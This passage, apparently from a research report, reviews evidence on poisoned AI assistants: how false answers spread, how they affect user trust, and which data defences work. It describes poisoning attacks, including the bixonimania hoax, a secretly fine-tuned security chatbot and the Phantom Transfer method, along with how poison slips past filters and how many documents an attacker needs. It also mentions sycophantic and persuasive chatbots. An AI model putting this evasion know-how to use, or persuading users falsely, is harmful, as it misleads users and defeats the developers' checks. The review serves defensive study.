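Corrections have a much larger effect when R is close to 1. If they prevent a quarter of the sharing, an R of 0.9 falls to 0.675, and the total drops from 100,000 to about 30,800. An R of 0.4 falls to 0.3, and the total drops only from 16,700 to 14,300.

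A common source can also do a lot of harm without any sharing (R = 0). An assistant that gives a false answer to 500 people a day for two months misinforms 30,000 people. The model also wrongly assumes that every share reaches new people. Friends often know the same people, so R tends to fall as a claim spreads through a group.

### How many people see a false answer?

Outsiders rarely know how many users ask a chatbot questions like those in an audit, so they usually can't use the audit's rate of false answers to estimate how many people receive them. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, points out that with a private chatbot there is "no post to flag" and no engagement figures to analyse. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for blocking false claims, but the point holds regardless.

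Grok's public replies usually reach few people beyond the person who asked. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these replies from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of the requests came in the middle of existing discussions, where casual readers are less likely to notice the answer.

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counts 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. A fault in one of these bots could mislead many users even if nobody reposted an answer.

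The median also doesn't reflect the rare reply that does spread. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes a dispute over whether protest footage shown by the broadcaster MSNBC dated from 2017. The footage was from 2025, but Grok had dated it to 2017, and users treated its answer as proof.

### Do people believe it?

People often accept false answers when they have no way to check them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and then answered again. One version of the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded people 48% of the time when they received no feedback, and 21% of the time when the researchers showed them the correct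 answer after each conversation.

The questions were difficult enough that students in a preliminary test chose the right one of two answers only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The 48% therefore applies to subjects people know little about, but most customers who ask what a kettle's lining is made of also know little about the subject.

Chatbots can also change beliefs that people have already thought about. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The participants then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against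 it. The standard version raised belief by a similar amount, 11.9 points.

When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. A fact-checker would find this hard to flag. However, these chatbots tried to persuade people over a whole conversation. A poisoned answer usually mentions a false claim once, so it probably has less effect on somebody who already has an opinion.

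Errors in AI fact-checks also affect belief. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines. According to PsyPost, 2,159 Americans each saw 40 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true from false. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

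The more recent experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand had a better result. Fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of 1,592 participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. The bots may have improved since 2023, but people who trust a fact-checker because it is usually right are also likely to believe its mistakes. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64%.

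### Do they pass it on?

Belief does not necessarily lead to sharing. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues had 1,272 people write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. The chatbots had permission to invent evidence. These are the changes after a chatbot was told to argue for the theory:

| Chatbot | Belief, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory |
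|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 percentage points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite the instruction. With the other three chatbots, belief rose substantially, but none of the increases in sharing was statistically significant. Chatbots that argued against the theories had a much larger effect on sharing, reducing the proportion of people who would publish a supporting post by 23.9 percentage points.

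Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say publicly because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the result may not apply to a warning about lead in a kettle, since warning the neighbours looks considerate, whereas posting about a secret government plot can be embarrassing. The participants also never published anything. They only said what they would share, which is a rough guide to what people do share.

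The best-known evidence on actual sharing predates today's chatbots. In 2018, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral published a study of about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter. A cascade is the chain of reposts that starts from one original post. According to *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), false rumours reached more people than true ones, passed through more rounds of reposting, and reached the same number of people six times faster. The top 1% of false rumours reached more than 1,000 users, which true ones rarely did. False rumours spread through many users passing them to one another rather than through a few large accounts broadcasting them.

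The common summary of this study, that lies spread faster than the truth, is too general. The researchers found the rumours through links to fact-checking sites, so their sample leaves out falsehoods that nobody thought worth checking, such as a wrong phone number. *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023) notes another exception in the same data, where the most-shared 1% of true claims produced more separate cascades per claim than false ones did. A claim can therefore reach many people through many small cascades, and a chatbot that gives hundreds of users the same false answer could start cascades of this kind.

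A later analysis of 126,301 Twitter cascades, *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), found that reposting of false rumours declined more steeply with time than reposting of true ones, but less steeply with each further round of reposting. In terms of the model, R changes as a rumour spreads, so a single value cannot describe the whole cascade.

More sharing may not change what people believe, either. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulated influence campaigns, cites a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues in *Science*. According to the study's title, reshares spread political news but "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions". The experiment covered political news in general, on which people often already have firm views.

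### Does a correction catch up?

A correction can work well if it reaches the person who was misled. After the conversations in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, another chatbot told the misled participants that they had been deceived and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But these participants received a personal correction within minutes. Someone who reads a false answer in a private chat may never learn this, because the operator can fix the assistant without telling the people it misinformed.

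Corrections of public posts are usually late. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) cites a 2014 study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours in which most reshares of the false ones came after a fact-check had appeared. On X, volunteers write corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post if enough contributors with different views rate them helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post, whereas Grok answered requests in under three minutes. Readers therefore often see Grok's verdict, right or wrong, long before anyone else has checked the claim.

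Most posts that users doubt never get a visible Community Note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Only 3.3% displayed a note, and 84.4% had no note at all. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged about half to be true. In a sample, Perplexity's model agreed with roughly four in five of Grok's verdicts.

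Wack and Warren's results suggest that people often doubt things that are true, which an attacker could exploit. For example, a kettle maker could plant text that leads assistants to dismiss a real recall as a hoax. Community Notes would be little help here, because X does not display notes that confirm a post is accurate.

### AI text that returns to the web

A false answer can also spread without anyone knowingly passing it on. Someone uses a chatbot to write a web page that repeats the falsehood, and another chatbot finds that page in a search. The fake news site that wrote up the Trump rabies hoax shows part of this process.

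Chatbots can now find a lot of AI text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages and estimated that about 24% of those that automated programs can collect contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links from other sites and 11.6% on those with the most. Search engines tend to rank poorly linked sites low, but in a data void those sites may be the only results.

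Chatbots cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated. This figure depends on a single program, which can make mistakes, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected their estimate for detection errors. More importantly, AI-generated text may be accurate. Neither study measured how many falsehoods return to the web this way.

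### An invented eye disease

The most nearly complete record of a planted falsehood concerns bixonimania, a fictitious eye condition. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show students where language models get their information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers released without peer review) in early 2024. The preprints were full of jokes. Their lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the preprints stated that the whole paper was made up.

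By April 2024, Copilot was describing bixonimania, an invented disease, as a relatively rare condition, and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström, who made up the disease, presents this as a lesson about training data, but the short delay between her texts and these answers suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the texts through search. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that a chatbot given only the symptoms suggested real conditions first, then bixonimania after ruling those out.

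A peer-reviewed article by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra then cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made the disease look more real to chatbots, though she gives no measurements. The journal withdrew the article in March 2026, citing three irrelevant references, including the one to the fictitious disease (*Retraction*, 2026). The authors disagreed with the decision. The retraction notice does not establish whether they had found the reference through a chatbot.

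In the bixonimania case, a planted falsehood reached chatbots and a journal, but nobody counted how many patients read about the condition, believed they had it or told someone else. No known study has tracked a poisoned answer from planting to sharing among the public.

One reason is the ethical concern, raised in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025), that research on misinformation could itself help to spread it. Costello and colleagues used mock posts to avoid this. Researchers can also use true information to study how people influence one another. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants judged a statement, saw other people's judgements and then revised their own. Some also saw the judgement of a bot that was always right, and their groups became more accurate. The same design with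 a bot that was always wrong would come closer to measuring the effect of poisoning, but the researchers would need to correct everyone afterwards.

### How much does AI add?

There is a good case that AI adds little to the misinformation people already encounter. Reifler and his co-authors studied what Americans saw online around the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that most came across relatively little content about election fraud, and that most of this content questioned the fraud claims. If even such a prominent falsehood reached people less often than many assume, a false answer to an obscure question would probably reach few people. Falsehoods also spread well without chatbots. Sadeghi describes how members of the US Congress repeated Russian stories about Ukrainian officials buying villas and yachts with Western aid.

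The opposing case is that AI answers carry authority and reach many people. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed advice from an AI 83% of the time and advice from another participant 65% of the time. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) argues that search may be the most consequential use of AI because people rely on it for decisions about health, money and voting. Someone who asks a question is also more likely to act on the answer than someone who scrolls past a post is to act on the post. AI answers can also lend authority to claims made elsewhere. According to Sadeghi, NewsGuard has found Chinese and Russian state media citing chatbots to support unsubstantiated stories.

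Both arguments can be right, but about different kinds of falsehood. A political rumour that is already popular gains little when a chatbot repeats it to a few more people. A false support phone number or a false claim about a drug interaction would never spread widely, but it can harm people one at a time if an assistant gives it to everyone who asks. The evidence for low sharing is therefore only modestly reassuring, because the most practical uses of poisoning don't depend on sharing.

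## What do toxic, false and failed answers do to users' trust?

A customer who gets a poisoned answer has to decide whether to ask the assistant again. Experiments only partly support the expectation that insults and gibberish will put her off, while a plausible false answer that she doesn't notice will leave her trust intact.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, and *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) quotes a common definition of it from Rousseau and colleagues (1998), the willingness to "accept vulnerability based on positive expectations" of another's intentions or behaviour. The paper also describes a model by Mayer and colleagues, in which trust depends on how able, well-meaning and honest the other party seems, and on how trusting a person is in general. An assistant that stops working seems less able, and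 one that insults people may make the company behind it seem ill-meaning. A false answer affects none of these judgements until someone notices it, but then it may affect all three.

Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on an answer. People can rely on an assistant they distrust, for instance because they have nobody else to ask.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is for the question at hand. Too much trust leads users to accept falsehoods and too little leads them to reject true answers, so a fall in trust is not always harmful.

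Gulati and Oliver (2026) describe several biases that can lead people to trust chatbots more without good evidence. One is the halo effect, where people take fluent or polite writing as a sign of accuracy. This bias also applies to a poisoned model that still writes well.

### Failures that users can see

Følstad and colleagues set up a chatbot for a fictitious bank and gave 257 people in Britain three tasks each. The chatbot failed at the first task, the second, the third or none, depending on the group. When it failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the person to rephrase it and then admitted that it could not help. About half the participants had high-stakes tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, and the others had routine ones, such as asking about loan rates. At the end, they rated their overall trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7:

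| Task at which the chatbot failed | High-stakes tasks | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third | 3.3 | 3.7 |

A failure at the last task lowered trust by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect, and a failure at the first task lowered it by about half as much. The stakes made no significant difference, perhaps because the participants' own money wasn't involved. Part of the drop may come from the wording of the questionnaire. One of its three statements was that the participant could "always rely on" the chatbot, which was hard to agree with after even one failure.

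Participants also rated how much they trusted the chatbot's help with each task. Failed tasks scored between 1.0 and 1.2. The next successful task scored between 5.0 and 6.1, about as high as tasks in the groups that saw no failure.

Følstad and colleagues suggest two reasons why early failures did less damage to overall trust. People remember recent failures better, and an early failure leaves time for later successes to repair trust. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the earliest failure was also followed by the most successes. If trust recovers mainly because of later successes, denial of service could do more lasting damage to a real shop than to this bank. The researchers paid participants to continue after a failure, but a customer can leave and never see the assistant work again.

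Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, followed the recovery of trust over a longer series. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. Trust fell immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. It took much longer to recover than participants' ratings of each answer's reliability, and some people still expressed distrust after many correct answers. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but their experiment cannot establish that early errors are worse than late ones, because everyone saw the error at the same point. In the bank experiment, the early failure did the least damage by the end.

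Wrong answers also make people less willing to use a chatbot again. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), this willingness averaged 3.58 after correct answers and 1.76 after incorrect ones, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. The study tested on-screen indicators of factuality, so its participants probably had more help spotting errors than most users get.

Needless refusals are failures too, but people's reactions depend on how the assistant refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge 3,840 replies to requests that might or might not be harmful. Partial answers, which were deliberately vague and gave no sign that the model was refusing, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. A company could use such answers to turn down dangerous requests politely, but an attacker could also use them to hide a kettle's fault,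 since a customer who gets a vague, pleasant answer is less likely to complain.

### Falsehoods that nobody points out

Jones and colleagues, whose experiments on persuasion by an always-wrong assistant came up earlier, also tested whether people learn to distrust it. In the groups compared here, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four of a participant's five conversations, or in none of them. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had originally answered. The table gives the share who switched to its answer:

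| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the fifth question. In the third, they had answered it correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so switching always meant giving up a right answer. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the assistant's influence. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

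In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as making errors more often than the always-right one, with averages of 4.0 and 3.0 out of 7. But this suspicion did not affect what they did in the final conversation.

Feedback helped people see that the assistant was wrong, but not why. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead participants, yet participants rated accidental error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A customer who notices a poisoned assistant's false answer will probably find it just as hard to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

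People sometimes lose trust in a model because of how it answers. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants who used a sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, trusted it less afterwards and followed its answers less often than a control group did. The control group's trust rose. Flattery may be easier to recognise than a false fact about an unfamiliar subject.

Looking for faults can make people more trusting. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to search a chatbot for problematic or unfair responses. Across 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems. In the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma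 Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, Tolsdorf explains that ordinary users lack effective strategies for testing a model and are especially likely to miss subtle harms.

Finding nothing is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to find anything. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that an assistant has a hidden fault, and that her questions would reveal such a fault one time in ten. If they reveal nothing, the chance becomes

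(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18, or 18%

She should be only slightly more confident than before. With a backdoor that needs a rare trigger, the change should be smaller still.

Citations can also lead people to trust an answer more than they should. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. They trusted answers less when the citations were random than when they were accurate, and people who checked the citations tended to rate the answers lower. Checking may have lowered their trust, or less trusting people may have been more likely to check.

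### A chatbot with planted bad advice

The experiment closest to a real poisoning is in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told 15 people that they were testing a company's new security chatbot, then had them use it to set up a work laptop. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced its model with one they had fine-tuned to give bad advice, such as running several antivirus programs at once or turning off the screen lock.

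No participant reported suspecting that the chatbot was compromised, but participants trusted the altered model less. They trusted it in 11 of the 28 cases that the researchers could classify (39%), compared with 34 of 42 (81%) for the original model. Even so, they completed 16 of the 30 altered tasks by following the bad advice. The exact number is uncertain because the counts in the paper's introduction add up to at least 20. After following the chatbot's instructions to open two network ports that should have stayed closed, one participant wrote that they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer.

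Some of the false advice did lower trust, because it conflicted with what people already knew. For example, most participants distrusted the advice about the screen lock, since the danger of leaving a work computer unlocked is obvious. They were more easily taken in by the antivirus advice, because two layers of protection sound better than one. But people who knew too little to choose an alternative often followed the advice despite their doubts.

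People also tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly described where to find a setting in Windows, even though accurate directions don't make the advice safe. One participant's trust rating rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 after the chatbot told them to disable the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the menu were accurate. An attacker could exploit this by putting harmful advice in an answer that is otherwise correct.

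The percentages are rough because there were only 15 participants. The participants also had no internet access and believed that their employer had supplied the chatbot. People at home could check the advice more easily, though many might not.

### Insults and bias

Much less is known about how offensive replies affect trust. According to Lit and colleagues, *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, a large survey by Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, found that people worry about offensive language from chatbots but think they are unlikely to encounter it. An insult might therefore have a larger effect because it would surprise them, but the survey did not expose anyone to insults.

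*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of chatbot use for emotional support, reports that people who saw more bias in a chatbot trusted it less and saw less benefit in using it. The authors interpret this as bias eroding trust, but people who already distrust a chatbot may also be quicker to see bias in it.

The closest experiment on a hurtful reply concerns apologies. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have given a boy the same advice. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. Across all the chatbot's errors, they generally preferred an explanation of what had gone wrong, but for this one they favoured apologies that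 acknowledged the emotional harm.

The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards. Participants also watched the slight happen to somebody else, and a stereotype about careers is much milder than the abuse that Tay and Grok posted. It is reasonable to expect open hatred to lower trust more than a wrong answer does, but none of these studies measures the difference.

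### Apologies, explanations and corrections

People who say they trust a chatbot again after it fails may still stop using it. Konopka and Wiesche (2026) simulated a chatbot failure in an online experiment with 261 people, which TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* summarises. The chatbot then apologised, asked the user where it had gone wrong, explained what had influenced its result, or offered alternative options. The human-like responses (apologies and questions) restored stated trust about as well as the technical ones (explanations and options). But significantly more people kept using the chatbot after the technical responses, a difference that a survey of trust alone would have missed.

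Martell and colleagues also compared three remedies: displaying confidence scores, explaining what the system could do, and letting users give feedback. Trust recovered at the same rate with each. Since every participant received one of the three, we can't tell whether any worked better than doing nothing.

It also matters who corrects a false claim. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot named Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, the correction came from Drew, from a web page or from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally, but the effects on trust in Drew differed:

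| Who corrected the claim | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Fall in belief (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 2.79 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 2.61 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 3.00 |

The differences in trustworthiness are about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect. The reported statistics imply that Sen and Lee analysed about 102 of the 120 participants. They conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility, but Drew made an error in every group, and they did not measure trust before the error. Drew may have lost credibility in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself.

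Drew's friendliness made matters worse for some people when the correction came from outside. One participant decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie. A poisoned assistant may often be corrected from outside, because it will probably keep repeating the false claim as long as the false document is in its store or the falsehood is in its weights, leaving the customer to learn the truth from a newspaper or a relative.

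### Other chatbots and public incidents

A failure in one chatbot might also lower trust in others, which researchers call spillover. The experiment with Drew offers weak evidence against this. People whose correction came from Dr. Kerry, a second chatbot, rated it 5.29 for trustworthiness, higher than Drew's 4.79. A chatbot can therefore earn trust by correcting another. However, Dr. Kerry had an expert's title and was right. Nobody rated it before Drew's error, so it might have scored even higher without that error.

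Some people do lose trust in language models in general. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) had not changed their trust in language models, while 20% reported a slight decrease and 31% a large one. One participant had gone back to ordinary web searches. Participants were describing their own past reactions, and some first learned about hallucinations from the survey. The spread of distrust to other chatbots may depend on whether people blame the technology, which gives them a reason to avoid all chatbots, or think that one company was careless, in which case they can switch to a competitor.

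Usage figures from before and after a public incident would be better evidence. The research on Grok described earlier offers only a rough indication. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted many fact-check requests in a period that included xAI's incidents of May and July 2025, and Wack and Warren found people still asking Grok to check posts in early 2026, so people did not abandon it altogether. But neither study was designed to measure a loss of users, and some could have left even though the total number of requests was large. Some people may also have used Grok more out of curiosity about the scandal.

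A better test would compare Grok with a competitor:

effect of the incident = (Grok after − Grok before) − (competitor after − competitor before)

Suppose Grok's daily requests fell from 100,000 to 80,000 and a competitor's from 100,000 to 90,000. The formula gives a loss of 10,000, which assumes the incident did not cause the competitor's decline. If the scandal caused all of that decline too, Grok's real loss would be 20,000, and the formula would miss half of it. Researchers would therefore also need a measure of normal demand, such as requests in the same weeks of other years.

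### How far the results carry over

Except for the altered security chatbot, these experiments mostly staged ordinary mistakes. They were also short. Half of the participants in the bank study finished within about 12 minutes, and Drew's users chatted for about 15. A customer who has relied on an assistant for a year might forgive one bad answer more easily, or feel more betrayed by it.

Trust scores from different studies are also hard to compare. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues point out that researchers often adapt or invent their own questionnaires because few validated ones exist. A one-point fall in trust in the bank's chatbot may therefore not mean the same as a one-point fall in trust in Drew.

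Participants did not know about an attacker when they rated their trust, because Lit and colleagues revealed the deception only after the last questionnaire. Trust researchers distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity, and users could see poisoning as either. If a stranger planted a false review, customers may blame the shop for poor security or see it as a fellow victim. If an employee changed the system prompt, as happened at xAI in May 2025, customers may doubt the company's honesty.

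General warnings are a poor substitute for telling people about a specific attack. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data and found no significant effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports in its title that a warning may change people's opinion of a chatbot without changing its influence.

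### When distrust is right

Distrust is a correct response when it reduces reliance on answers that are likely to be false or too costly if they are. Let a be the share of an assistant's answers on a subject that are true, B the benefit of following a true answer, and H the harm of following a false one. Following an answer is worthwhile on average if

a × B > (1 − a) × H

If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a customer benefits on average from relying on its answers as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than 19 times the benefit of a right one. That accuracy is good enough for advice on descaling a kettle, but perhaps not for a phone number she will call to read out her card details. If poisoning reduces accuracy on one subject to 50%, the harm has to be smaller than the benefit. She should then be much more careful about that subject, but she has little reason to doubt the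 assistant's other answers unless the poisoning may have affected them too.

Blanket distrust makes users reject true answers as well as false ones. Suppose an assistant gives 950 true answers and 50 false ones, and its users accept 90% of both. After a scandal, they accept only 60% of both. They now believe 15 fewer false answers but reject 285 more true ones. If their acceptance had fallen to 60% only for false answers, they would have avoided the same 15 without rejecting any more true ones.

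People who know something about a subject can be harder to persuade of a falsehood than of the truth. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversations were about questions that participants had answered confidently. In those conversations, the assistant persuaded participants 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. This difference disappeared on questions they were unsure about.

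The study of the security chatbot contains both kinds of distrust. Five of the eight cases of distrust in the original model were justified, because they concerned the screen lock, for which even this model had suggested needlessly long delays. In another case, a participant distrusted sound advice to encrypt the laptop because they did not expect a chatbot to know their employer's policy, which is a good reason to ask the employer but not to leave the laptop unencrypted.

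## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers and operators can defend an application at each point where text enters it. Most defences that researchers have tested stop crude attacks but miss careful ones. Nearly all of them also discard good data or block harmless answers.

### Checking where data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. It lets a developer leave out a source without having to find anything wrong in the text itself, which is useful because faulty text often looks normal. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI training use to feed deliberately faulty text and code to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Three researchers checked 322 of the service's documents and found a false claim, a misused or invented programming function, or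 broken logic in 68% of them.

The team then ran Poison Fountain's output through four public sets of filters for preparing training data. The filters for code passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95% of ordinary code from GitHub, because they check whether code is well formed, not whether it works. The three sets of filters for text passed 0.1%, 13% and 50.8%. Most removals came from a rule requiring that most words in a document contain a letter, which removed genuine technical manuals even more often. Format could matter more than content. One set of filters kept 91.9% of the nonsense pages the researchers generated with a full stop at the end of each paragraph, but only 16.4% of those without the full stops.

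Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch for web addresses that people have announced online as sources of such text. A list of these addresses would have covered only about 11% of the distinct documents they found in a public web archive. Three announced addresses accounted for 564 documents, while 4,353 came from two sites that none of the posts they collected had mentioned.

They did not test whether excluding sources protects a model, so this use of provenance is only a recommendation. It would also do little against an attacker who posts a comment on a reputable newspaper's website.

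### Filtering the training examples

Filters work well on poisoned data that looks odd. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested one filter that checks for unusual word frequencies and another that uses a language model to find suspicious themes. Both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was a strange word.

The researchers then created poisoned training data with nothing odd in it. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it answer ordinary questions briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked plain and concise, such as one converting a temperature. Yet models trained on them often named the target when asked for their favourite country or president.

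No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The same kinds of filter flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they did about as well as random selection. Even a language model that had a full description of the attack and its target missed nearly all of the poisoned examples. Having another model reword every answer helped more, but not reliably. It cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

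In the main tests of this attack, every training example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the percentage of poison rather than the number of examples. The attack is therefore a greater threat to an organisation that downloads a whole dataset from an unknown source than to one that collects text from millions of websites.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of a filter that removes text with high perplexity. At a setting that discarded at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. A filter that removes examples with high loss, which had caught half the poison in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, failed for the same reason. After two epochs, almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean ones. Removing the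 examples with the lowest loss would have worked much better, but a defender would have to know in advance that the poison had low loss.

Results are similar for data from many contributors. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that rates quality. Most configurations caught no poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) attributes such failures to filters checking each example separately, when poison works through the combined effect of many. That paper deals with images and captions, but the explanation should apply to text too.

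Some filters compare new data with verified examples. According to *SAGE* (2026), these methods assume anywhere from 100 verified examples to a fifth of the training data. Methods that assume less knowledge tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisoned examples.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a developer has a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned documents (95% recall) but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The filter would flag about 238 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones.

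poisoned documents caught: 250 × 0.95 ≈ 238

poisoned documents missed: 250 × 0.05 ≈ 12

clean documents flagged: 999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 43 flagged documents is poisoned. Deleting every flagged document removes 1% of the data. That is a small loss in pretraining, where one set of filters that Zhang and colleagues tested kept only 8.7% of raw web pages. But the loss may be uneven, since a filter that reacts to unusual formatting could remove most of the technical manuals and hardly any news. Having people read the flagged documents before deletion would take about 170 hours, at a minute per document.

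Real pretraining sets are much larger than a million documents. The largest model in the 250-document experiments trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents. At the same false-alarm rate, the filter would flag more than 1.5 million clean documents to catch the same 238 poisoned ones.

The 12 missed documents would probably be too few for the attacker, since even 100 failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. But he can plant more. To have 250 left after filtering, he needs

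250 ÷ 0.05 = 5,000 documents

That is 20 times the work, and it makes the attack easier to notice because about a third of the flagged documents would then be poisoned. Writing poison that the filter misses may take less work. Recall against Phantom Transfer was 6% at best, and at that rate 235 of the original 250 documents would get through.

A developer can reduce false alarms by deleting only the documents that two filters both flag. Two filters like this one would both flag about 226 poisoned documents and only 100 clean ones if their errors were independent, but in practice they would often make the same mistakes. A developer can also replace suspicious responses instead of deleting them, as Optimus does, so that a false alarm does less harm.

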